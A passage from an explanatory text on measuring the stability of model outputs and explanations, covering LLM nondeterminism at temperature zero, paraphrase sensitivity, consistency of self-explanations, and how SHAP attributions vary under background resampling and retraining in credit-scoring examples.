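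### A worked case from essay scoring

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared human and AI raters on a Chinese exam. Thirty students each wrote two stories and two email replies, for a total of 120 essays. Two trained human raters and seven language models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored every essay from 0 to 6. All seven models are now several generations old, so the results are more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about current AI grading.

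With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. The variance components explain the gap. In the AI scores on the email tasks, the variance from real differences between students was 0.345, the student-by-task variance was 0.433, the student-by-rater variance was 0.021, and the remaining variance was 0.396. Averaging over two tasks and two raters gives a coefficient of 0.345 / (0.345 + 0.433/2 + 0.021/2 + 0.396/4) = 0.51. The human scores on the same tasks had a much smaller remaining variance, 0.088, and a coefficient of 0.72.

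Human raters differed more than the models in overall strictness, but less in how they ordered the students. A relative coefficient leaves out differences in strictness, so it favours the humans here. Adding the missing components from the same analysis gives absolute coefficients on the email task of 0.63 for the humans and 0.48 for the models, a smaller lead for the humans than the relative coefficients show.

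The study also shows that a narrow test can make a result look more reliable than it is. The usual inter-rater coefficient compares two raters on a single task, and for human raters on the email task it was 0.85. When Song and colleagues estimated how well one rating of one email would generalize to other emails, the figure fell to 0.54, and for the AI raters it fell from 0.65 to 0.29. Both calculations use the same scores, but only the second treats a student's knack for that particular email as error rather than real ability. Similarly, if an auditor tests an explanation at only one branch and reports high agreement among analysts, her result doesn't extend to other branches.

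These coefficients rest on 30 students and, on the human side, only two raters, so small differences between them mean little.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Comparing runs in pairs can make a small study look large, because five runs make ten pairs and 20 runs make 190. Suppose four runs name the same top three features and the fifth names three others. Six of the ten pairs have a Jaccard distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, for an average of 0.40. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.16, which is too small because all four disagreements come from one run. The average drops to 0 without that run and rises to 0.50 without any one of the others. The standard error based on leaving out one run at a time is 0.40, as large as the average.

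*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) measures how much language models' analyses of customer feedback vary between runs. It uses this leave-one-out method for one experiment and resamples whole runs for another. The correction can change how strong a conclusion appears. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) cites a benchmark comparison whose p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.04 once the analysis allowed for shared members. Repeated measurements of the same case cause a similar problem. In an example from *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, researchers measure two rats ten times each. The p-value is below one in a million if they count 20 independent measurements, and 0.29 if they count two rats. Similarly, ten reruns on each of two loan files provide evidence about only two files.

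Another common error is to read "no significant difference" as stability. In the bank's test, 12 decisions in 100 changed with the wording and 11 changed on a plain rerun. The difference of one percentage point is far from significant. But if the two figures came from separate sets of 100 files, the 90% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −6 to +8 points. If the bank can tolerate a difference of at most 3 points, the test was too small to establish whether wording is harmless.

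Equivalence testing requires the auditor to show that results are stable. Tomek and colleagues explain the usual rule: the auditor may conclude that a difference is negligible only if the whole 90% interval lies within the tolerance. With 2,000 files in each set and the same rates, the interval would run from about −0.7 to +2.7 points, and the auditor could conclude that the difference is negligible. If the test is large enough, a real difference can be both statistically significant and within the tolerance.

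*Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* (2026) reports two non-significant results, only one of which supports equivalence. The tolerance was 0.20 standard deviations in either direction. The first estimate was 0.015 and its whole interval fell within the limits, which supports equivalence. The second was −0.102 and its interval crossed the limit, so it was inconclusive. Both would have passed at a tolerance of 0.25, and neither would have passed at 0.10. Because the choice of tolerance can change the conclusion, Lakens (2017) recommends fixing the limits in advance in *Equivalence Tests*, a widely used introduction to the method.

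Averages can also hide the cases that matter. A mean top-3 Jaccard distance of 0.05 across 100 applicants could mean that 90 always get the same three reasons while ten usually see one replaced. Hwang and colleagues therefore report the share of comparisons that exceed their baseline. In a NIST example that looks at outputs, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions. On one set, about simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, and scores varied mostly between easy and hard questions. On the other, about logical validity, the questions were more alike in difficulty, but the models were less consistent when they answered the same question again. A user who gets a wrong answer could therefore learn much more by asking again on the logic questions than on the table questions.

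## Repeating the same question to a language model

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each file and writes a decision and a reason. To get the repeat baseline, the auditor sends an identical request several times, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. She uses the same settings as the bank's staff and counts how often the decision or the reason changes.

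Retyping the same question may not give the model the same input. Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently between runs, that the model also receives whatever the surrounding system adds, such as retrieved documents, stored memories and search results. If the bank's system looks up the applicant's current balance, the model may receive different facts in two runs an hour apart. The auditor can replay saved copies of this material to isolate the model's own variation, or leave the lookups live to measure the variation a loan officer would see. She should report which method she used and the model's version, which the provider may later change.

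A few matching runs are weak evidence that a model's decision is stable. If the model departs from its usual decision on a file 10% of the time, ten runs will all give the usual decision about 35% of the time. Ten matching runs are consistent, at the 95% level, with a departure rate as high as 26%.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, which the software uses to draw a token at random. Before the conversion, the software divides the scores by a setting called temperature, which controls how random the draw is. Suppose "refuse" scores 2, "approve" scores 1, and everything else is negligible. The probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at 0.5. At zero, the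 software takes the token with the highest score, so the answer should always be "refuse".

That only works if the scores are the same each time. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000 twice and ends with 1000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. A large language model performs billions of additions for each token, and doing them in a different order can slightly change the scores.

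The order changes because servers process several users' requests in batches. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to the size of these batches. The software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches to keep all the processors busy. The same batch would give the same result every time, but a loan officer can't see or control how many other people are using the server. According to Thinking Machines, the operations a language model normally uses to generate text don't vary because of parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. That is a common alternative explanation, and it can apply to some other programs.

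The company tested this by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but the model generates each word based on the ones before it, so small differences led to others.

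Thinking Machines then rewrote the key operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The company measured how much the change slowed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after the company improved one component.

More precise arithmetic also helps. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small language models at temperature zero on all 12 combinations of two types of graphics processor (GPU), two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They tested each combination in three number formats: BF16 (common in practice), FP16 and FP32. The table shows how much the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied across the 12 setups.

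| Format | Bits for the digits | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 points | 0.12 points |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points and the 9.15 figure looks more dramatic than it is. On MATH500, more than 90% of the model's answers differed somewhere in their text between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Accuracy there varied by only about a point, so most of these differences either didn't change whether the final answer was correct or cancelled out. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues built a hybrid that stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32 bits, which used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%.

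Rounding matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts in token probabilities directly in four models on several types of GPU. In every model, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. Short answers made of near-certain tokens should therefore repeat most consistently. The shifts also affect random draws at higher temperatures, so fixing the random seed does not remove them.

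A server that always returns the same answer helps an auditor replay a disputed decision. But it would return "refuse" every time even if "refuse" and "approve" were almost equally likely, and a trivial change to the file could then reverse the decision. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a temperature above zero, with error bars, when there is enough compute, and FP32 for a single run at temperature zero.

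### Comparing answers by meaning

Yes-or-no decisions are easy to compare, but paragraphs of advice are harder because their wording can differ when they agree and nearly match when they conflict. One common approach is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and software scores the similarity of two lists, with 1 as the maximum. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), researchers asked a DeepSeek model the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times. The average similarity between runs was 0.664 overall and 0.750 for questions that asked what data and sources the paper used.

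These figures show which questions produce more variation, but not whether any two answers conflict. "HTTPS guarantees only encryption" and "HTTPS guarantees not only encryption" differ by one word and contradict each other. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, warn that embeddings can place contradictory claims close together. They prefer entailment, where a second model estimates the probability that one statement follows from another. Two statements with the same meaning should each follow from the other, so the software estimates the probability in both directions and averages the two results.

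Averaging the probabilities that each explanation follows from the other can also mislead. "We refused because of your debts" follows from "We refused because of your credit card debts", but not the other way round. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 0.50, the same as for a pair where the scorer is unsure in both directions. The auditor should therefore keep the two probabilities separate and read some of the low-scoring pairs herself, since an extra detail may be harmless or may change what the applicant does.

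Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, used entailment to test how consistently language models give security advice. They took 270 questions from real users' conversations with chatbots and put each to five models ten times at default settings. Three of the models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7) then picked out the sentences in every model's answers, including their own, that addressed each item on a checklist for that question. The researchers compared only those sentences, across all 45 pairs of runs. On 50 pairs they read themselves, entailment matched their judgement better than two embedding methods did. They counted a question as consistently answered if its average score was above 0.5.

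| Model | Questions answered consistently | Average quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT 5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

Llama 4 gave the most consistent answers, though it led GPT 5.5 by only one question. It ranked last for quality, with good answers on average to only 47% of the questions. The three commercial models could search the web, so some of their variation may come from the search results.

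The 0.5 threshold is lenient. Suppose a model is asked ten times whether a website is safe and answers yes seven times and no three times. A perfect scorer gives 1 to each pair of answers that agrees and 0 to each pair that doesn't. The yes answers form 21 agreeing pairs and the no answers form three. The average over all 45 pairs is 24/45 = 0.53, so the question counts as consistently answered.

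High quality scores did not rule out contradictions either. When asked whether HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 gave one answer that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the site's domain, and another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10. In another case, two answers from Gemini 3.1 agreed on the default file permissions for Linux, but only one recommended stricter permissions for private data. Someone who got the other answer might leave private files more exposed.

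### Rewording the question

People rarely word a question the same way, so the auditor also needs to know whether ordinary rewording changes the answer. "Should the bank approve this loan?" and "Is this a loan the bank should approve?" have the same meaning. "Is there any reason to refuse this loan?" is a different question, because a sound application may still have a weakness. A paraphrase also should not add hints about who is asking, because that is a separate test condition.

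In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write several versions of each question. They dropped any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since it would barely test anything. A language model then checked that each remaining version asked for exactly the same information, and an entailment model checked that the version and the original followed from each other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed 92–98% of the time, depending on the dataset.

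Even a small error rate matters when each question has several versions. If 4% of the paraphrases changed the question and each question had five of them, about 18% of the sets would contain at least one of these faulty paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a stricter check that used several judges. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had two language models separately judge whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the task's constraints, read naturally and changed the wording substantially. The researchers dropped a rewrite if either model judged that it failed on any point. They did not use the tested models' answers to decide which rewrites to keep, because doing so would have biased the result.

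Across 13 models and four sets of factual and mathematical questions, Faghih and colleagues found that rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points. But on as many as 23% of questions, either the model's original answer or its most common answer across the different wordings was right and the other was wrong. In up to 47% of the sets of wordings, the model answered correctly for at least one wording and incorrectly for another. If ten answers go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, average accuracy stays the same.

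The newest models in that study, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, are several generations old. The researchers also treated decoding as deterministic and attributed the changes to wording. But a hosted model can change its answer even at temperature zero, so the auditor would need to rerun identical prompts to know how much of the 23% or 47% is due to the paraphrases.

More recent evidence is mixed. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed 8–23% of the answers. The most stable model still changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence introducing the task varied. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* asked models what to protect first, for example a dog or a watercolour painting left out in the rain. Across 262 questions, paraphrasing did not reliably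 change how often any of four models put the dog, or its equivalent, first. Individual choices may still have switched in both directions, since this result covers only overall rates.

If wording matters, the bank can ask each question in several ways and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% with the original wording and 89.7% averaged over all wordings. Taking its most common answer to each problem raised the score to 93.6%. This makes the output more dependable, but it doesn't help a loan officer who asks only once.

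### When the answer stays the same but the reason changes

Asking a model for a reason can change its answer. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had four models classify images, first without an explanation and then with four increasingly formal kinds of explanation. Accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with the most formal kind, a difference of about 15 images in 416. The auditor should therefore measure the baseline with the same request for a reason that the bank will use.

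She should also separate changes in the decision from changes in the reason. Suppose she sends one file ten times and gets eight refusals and two approvals. The stated reason is debts in five refusals, time in the job in the other three, and steady income in both approvals. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 29 agree on the decision (64%) but only 14 agree on the reason (31%). The second figure is low partly because an approval ought to have a different reason from a refusal. Shukla and colleagues propose measuring the stability of reasons only among runs that share the most common answer. Here that means the eight refusals, where 13 of 28 pairs (46%) give the same reason, and this figure is the one that matters to a refused applicant.

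A model's stated reasons can change much more between repeated runs when it uses its own words than when it chooses from a fixed list. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, had language models match clients to financial advisers and name the three most important factors in order. When the researchers asked again, an average of 93% of the positions in the list changed if the models could use their own words, compared with 24% if they had to choose from the 18 fields in the client's profile. In a second task, rating the risk of messages sent to a chatbot, the figures were 86% and 24%.

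Much of the gap probably comes from wording, since the measure counts "existing debts" and "high debt" as different. Even the 24% may overstate how often a factor appeared or disappeared, because two factors that swap places count as two changes. The drawback of a fixed list is that the model can't cite a reason that isn't on it.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared models' self-explanations across three kinds of prompt. The models decided whether two records described the same thing, such as a camera, and scored how much each field had mattered. One prompt asked only for this, the second also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third supplied ten worked examples. The researchers compared the resulting rankings of the fields using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of fields is in the same order and 0 if only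 half are. Tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5, meaning about 80% of pairs kept their order.

These prompts differ in more than wording, especially the one with worked examples, which included explanations for the model to imitate. The study also reports that overall scores varied by less than 5% between repeated runs, but individual explanations may have varied more.

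Models' reports about themselves can also change when a situation is described differently. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) asked four models how aversive they found a task and let them use a tool that changed the description of the situation but not its functional state. After using the tool, Opus 4.5's average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4.66 to 3.14. GPT-5.1's fell only from 2.08 to 1.72 and had mostly recovered within five further steps.

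A model may repeatedly give the same reason for its answer and still leave out a factor that mattered more. Pawar and colleagues changed one field of a client's profile at a time and counted how often the model recommended a different adviser. In 57.6% of cases, at least one field the model had not named affected the recommendation more than the weakest of the three it had named.

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that such tests of faithfulness are complicated by the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. Pawar and colleagues ran each edited profile three times but compared the results with a single original decision. An auditor who uses their method should also rerun the original profile, to measure how much the decision varies without any edits.

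## Rerunning feature attributions

The bank's original scoring model draws nothing at random when it scores a file, so the applicant gets 0.35 every time, but her SHAP values can still change. The auditor can find out why with two sets of reruns. She first keeps the model and the file fixed and lets the software draw a new comparison group each time, which shows how much the explanation depends on the software's sampling. She then fixes the comparison group and retrains the model with new random seeds to see how much the explanation depends on which of several equally good models the bank happened to train.

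### Resampling the comparison group

The model needs a value for every feature, even one that SHAP treats as absent. The software fills in missing values from the comparison group, called background data, and averages the model's scores over those rows. Using every past customer is slow, so analysts often use a sample of about 100, and the averages differ slightly from sample to sample.

Suppose a simple model lowers an applicant's score by 0.010 for every $1,000 of debt and raises it by 0.005 for every $1,000 of income. A feature's SHAP value in this model is its weight times the applicant's distance from the background average. For an applicant who owes $20,000 and earns $25,000, background averages of $10,000 of debt and $44,000 of income give contributions of −0.100 from debt and −0.095 from income. With a different background sample that averages $10,500 of debt and $45,000 of income,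 the contributions become −0.095 and −0.100. The Euclidean distance between the two explanations is only 0.007, but the top reason has changed from debt to income.

Shifts of this size are ordinary. If debts have a standard deviation of $10,000 and incomes one of $20,000, the averages of 100 random rows will typically be off by about $1,000 and $2,000. Suppose the first sample matched the whole customer base and errors in the two averages are independent. Two random samples would then disagree about the top reason 46% of the time. If the true gap between the contributions were 0.05 instead of 0.005, the samples would disagree less than 0.1% of the time. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also reports that better-separated features gave more stable top-*k* lists in simulations.

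Hwang and colleagues tested how often this happens in practice. They used two small data sets (German Credit, with 988 people, and Diabetes, with 392) and two large ones (ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, with about 45,000 each). On each, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which combines many small trees), a plain neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer built for tables. They then explained every test case five times, with a different random seed and 100 background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The results for FT-Transformer were:

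| Data set | Test cases | Pairs with different top three | Pairs with different leading feature | Cases where the five runs did not all agree on the leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the two small data sets, most changes were below the top feature. On Give Me Some Credit, a person who asked twice for the main reason would have had a 43% chance of getting two different answers. The software could try every combination of that data set's ten features, so the variation likely comes from the new background rows. German Credit has 16 features, and the software tried at most 1,024 of the 65,536 combinations, so some of its variation may come from which combinations were tried rather than from the background rows.

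The share of comparisons in which Euclidean distance exceeded its reference value rounded to 0% for every data set and model. The thresholds partly explain the contrast with the top-three results. The Euclidean reference, a null model of random attributions, assumes that the sizes of the contributions in every explanation add up to 0.4. For ten features, its lowest value is about 0.125, many times the distances that sampling usually produced. For the top-three list, the null model's threshold was so low that any change in membership exceeded it. The 42.9% figure is a plain count with no threshold, so it is the strongest evidence in the study.

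### Why confident predictions were not safe

Explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several models had less stable explanations for their more certain predictions. Hwang and colleagues suggest this is because many features in that dataset have small and nearly equal contributions, although they did not test whether this was the cause.

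This is plausible because SHAP values add up to the difference between a person's score and the background average. Only 6.7% of people in this data set defaulted, so suppose the average predicted risk is 7%. If the model confidently predicts a 3% risk for someone, the SHAP values of the ten features must add up to −0.04, and the gaps between them will be tiny unless large contributions cancel out. For someone with an uncertain prediction of 50%, the values must add up to 0.43.

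The reasons given for a confident refusal can also change between runs. FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the top three reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while in another they were savings, checking account status and credit history. No feature made the top three in more than three of the five runs. This was an extreme case, since the median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four runs.

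Using more background rows makes attributions more stable. With 1,600 rows instead of 100, the share of pairs with a different top three on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49% to 19%. In the simple model above, the same increase would cut disagreement about the top reason from 46% to 14%. But the computation can be slow. Explaining the 9,000 test cases once with 100 rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Picking 100 rows to resemble the full data reduced disagreement about the leading feature only from 42.9% to 32.0%. Some set-ups hardly vary, such as two data sets in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* for which SHAP gave nearly identical attributions on every run.

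### Stable runs that answer a different question

The auditor could also replace the random sample with K-Means, which groups similar past customers and uses one representative profile per group. K-Means finds nearly the same groups each time, so the explanations barely change between runs, but they can differ from explanations that use the full training data as background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed from the full-background list in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, against 6% with random samples.

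For example, suppose a model lowers the score only for debts above $15,000, and two past customers owe $10,000 and $18,000. The second customer gets the lower score, but a single profile with their average debt of $14,000 would not. K-Means can also produce a profile that combines one customer's debt with another's income, even if no real customer resembles it.

The difference is an error if the bank promises to explain why the applicant scored below its past customers and uses K-Means only to save time. The software may still correctly explain why she scored below these 100 profiles. The bank should therefore choose the comparison group before it chooses a shortcut. Similarly, fixing the random seed makes the software return the same reasons every time, but those reasons still come from one arbitrary sample of customers.

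### Retraining the model

Retraining can change an explanation even if the explanation software works perfectly, because the new model may use the features differently. Neural networks start from random weights and process the data in random order. XGBoost usually trains each tree on a random part of the data. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that with this sampling turned off, all 50 of its XGBoost models ranked the features identically.

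The same paper compared retraining with background sampling on the Breast Cancer data, which describe tumours with 30 measurements. It counted a pair of features as unstable if their order reversed in more than 10% of comparisons. For one neural network, resampling 50 background rows made 11% of pairs unstable, and resampling 200 rows made 4% unstable. Training 20 networks with different seeds made 87% unstable, though this figure may be too high because the test cases could also differ between seeds. For XGBoost, holding the test cases fixed cut the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

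Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining generally contributed more to the variation in attributions than resampling did on their two small data sets, and less on their two large ones. A model varies less when trained on more data, while a sample of 100 rows is just as noisy however large the data set is. The auditor therefore needs both sets of reruns, since either can be the larger source of variation.

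Retraining is especially likely to reorder correlated features, but only if they are similarly important. In the Breast Cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between XGBoost models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. On real loans from Lending Club, *The Attribution Impossibility* found three correlated groups of features but no unstable pairs. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants got a different top reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

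Individual features can change rank between runs even when the overall agreement score is high. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the seed, and ranked 79 features by their average importance across accounts. The credit limit came first in 96 models, and Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.98. Yet one feature near the middle took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The result supports a claim that the credit limit matters most overall, but it gives little information about whether the third reason in one customer's letter would stay the same.

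Retrained models sometimes fall into distinct groups. Bensmail (2025), in *EvoXplain*, trained 200 neural networks on each of five splits of the Adult Income data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Accuracy was about 85% throughout, but on every split the SHAP explanations formed two clusters, each with a substantial share of the networks. On the Breast Cancer data they formed only one. A single cluster is compatible with the 87% of unstable pairs above, because features of nearly equal importance can change order many times within it.

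Results vary widely. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes a set of heart-risk models in which two blood pressure measures were the most important features in one model and ranked at the bottom in some others. By contrast, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) reports almost perfectly stable word attributions across 100 language models, on a task simple enough for all of them to reach 100% accuracy.

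One remedy is to average the SHAP values of many models. In the loan simulation, averages over 25 models gave every refused applicant a stable top reason, though some reasons were tied. But the lender used only one of those models to refuse each applicant, and the average may not describe that model. If the models form two clusters, the average may describe neither. The lender can solve this by basing its decisions on the average of the 25 models' scores. Because Shapley values are additive, the averaged SHAP values are then exactly those of the averaged model, as long as they all use the same comparison group.

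The bank can also train its models in a way that makes them change less. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied what happens when a model continues training on slightly different data. They derived an upper bound on how far the model's weights move:

distance moved ≤ √(*L* × *d* / *γ*) + *C*

Here *d* is the distance between the old and new data, *L* is how sharply the model can respond to a change in its input, *γ* is the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and *C* is a small constant. More weight decay should therefore make the model and its explanations change less. A gradient explanation measures how fast the output changes with each feature. On life expectancy data, raising *γ* from 0 to 0.01 cut the average change in these explanations from 0.201 to 0.010. Weight decay tends to shrink the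 gradients, which may account for some of the fall, but the researchers report that lists of top features also change less.

### Accuracy is no substitute for a stability test

Banks already measure accuracy, so it would help if accurate models also had stable explanations. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested whether they do in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, a benchmark of global interpretations, which describe a whole model or data set instead of a single case. For prediction tasks, they compared 14 methods for ranking features, from linear model coefficients to Shapley values. They split each data set at random 100 times, trained on each split, and scored the overlap between the resulting top features from 0 to 1.

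Most stability scores were low, and the feature rankings were less stable than the predictions. No method was consistently the most stable. On one genetic data set, a method that shuffles each feature and measures how much worse a random forest then predicts scored above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. Simple models did not always do better than complex ones.

Accuracy did not reliably predict stability. Within a data set, the more accurate methods were usually no more stable, and only two data sets showed a significant link. In one of them, neural networks scored almost zero on both measures, which was enough to produce the link. When Gan and colleagues instead followed each method across data sets, no link remained significant after correction for multiple tests. An auditor therefore cannot infer stability from accuracy, or the reverse, although results varied so much between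 data sets that a weak link could have gone unnoticed.

The benchmark also tested clustering methods, which group data without using known labels. On a breast cancer dataset, the clusters found after compressing the data matched the known types no better than chance, but they were moderately stable from one split to the next.

### Small changes to the input

Another kind of rerun keeps the model fixed and changes the file slightly, for example by adding $100 to the applicant's income. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola introduced an influential version of this test in 2018. Their measure borrows from Lipschitz continuity, a mathematical limit on how fast a function can change. The auditor takes several inputs close to the original, divides the distance between each pair of explanations by the distance between the inputs, and keeps the largest ratio:

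*L*(*x*) = max over nearby *x*′ of ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖

where *e*(*x*) is the explanation for input *x*. A large value means that some small change to the file changes the explanation a great deal.

The ideal value is usually not zero. In the simple model above, an extra $1,000 of income raises the score by 0.005, so income's contribution should rise by the same amount, and an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong.

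Sampling noise can also dominate the measure. The two runs compared in the chapter on measures differed by 0.028 on an unchanged file. If the software draws new background rows for each explanation, noise of that size alone gives a ratio of 2.8 for two inputs 0.01 apart on a standardised scale, and 28 for inputs 0.001 apart. The auditor should therefore use the same background rows and seed for both explanations.

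A deeper objection, raised earlier about cut-offs, is that an explanation should change when the model's reasoning does. Testers often discard pairs of inputs that lead to different decisions, but this removes only the obvious cases. Suppose a model ignores missed payments until there are three. It refuses one applicant with two missed payments because of her debts, and another with three mainly because of the missed payments. The explanations should differ even though the decisions are the same and the files are nearly identical.

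The auditor can check such a case by removing one missed payment from each file and running the model again. If the first file's score stays the same but the second's rises, the change in the explanation matches a change in the model's behaviour, and she should not count it as instability. If the model responds in the same way to both files, the explanation method is more likely to have caused the change.

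### When two methods disagree

Two stable methods can still disagree. In the benchmark by Gan and colleagues, methods often ranked features differently on the same data. Methods of the same family, such as tree-based methods, agreed most. However, each method usually came with its own model, so much of the disagreement may reflect differences between models. Applying several methods to one trained model would rule out that explanation.

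Elangovan and Ting (2026) made such a comparison in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis, and measured how much each network's saliency maps changed between an early and a late stage of training. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The score is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one of them highlights, so 1 means no change.

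They drew the maps with two gradient-based methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. LayerCAM weights each location in the image separately, while Grad-CAM++ gives one weight to each of the network's internal feature maps.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 97.3% |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 93.6% |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 97.3% |

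InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, but it swaps places with second-placed DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's score falls from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. A manufacturer that wanted to make InceptionV3 look dependable could report only the LayerCAM result.

Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the method that produced them. They want researchers who make general claims to test at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and regulators to record which method a medical device uses. They reject the suggestion that a developer could choose the best method for the model and stick to it, because they say no agreed rule exists for making that choice. They accept in part the objection that the methods measure different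 things and ought to disagree, but argue that this is why a result from one method cannot support a claim about explanations in general.

The experiment supports that conclusion better than it supports their advice to prefer networks like DenseNet201, whose score hardly depends on the method. Similar scores do not mean that the two methods highlight the same regions. LayerCAM could consistently highlight one part of the lung while Grad-CAM++ consistently highlights another. DenseNet201 was also the least accurate of the three networks. Because the networks changed between the two stages, some of the changes in the maps may accurately reflect changes in the networks. The reported spread is across images, so it doesn't show whether a second training run would rank the networks in the same order.

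If SHAP and another method disagree, the bank therefore has reason to check first whether they measure the same thing. If they do, and they explain the same model, the auditor can change the disputed feature in the file and see which method better predicted the new score. Accepting the majority result would be a poor substitute, because methods from one family can share the same mistake.

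## Checking features and circuits found inside a model

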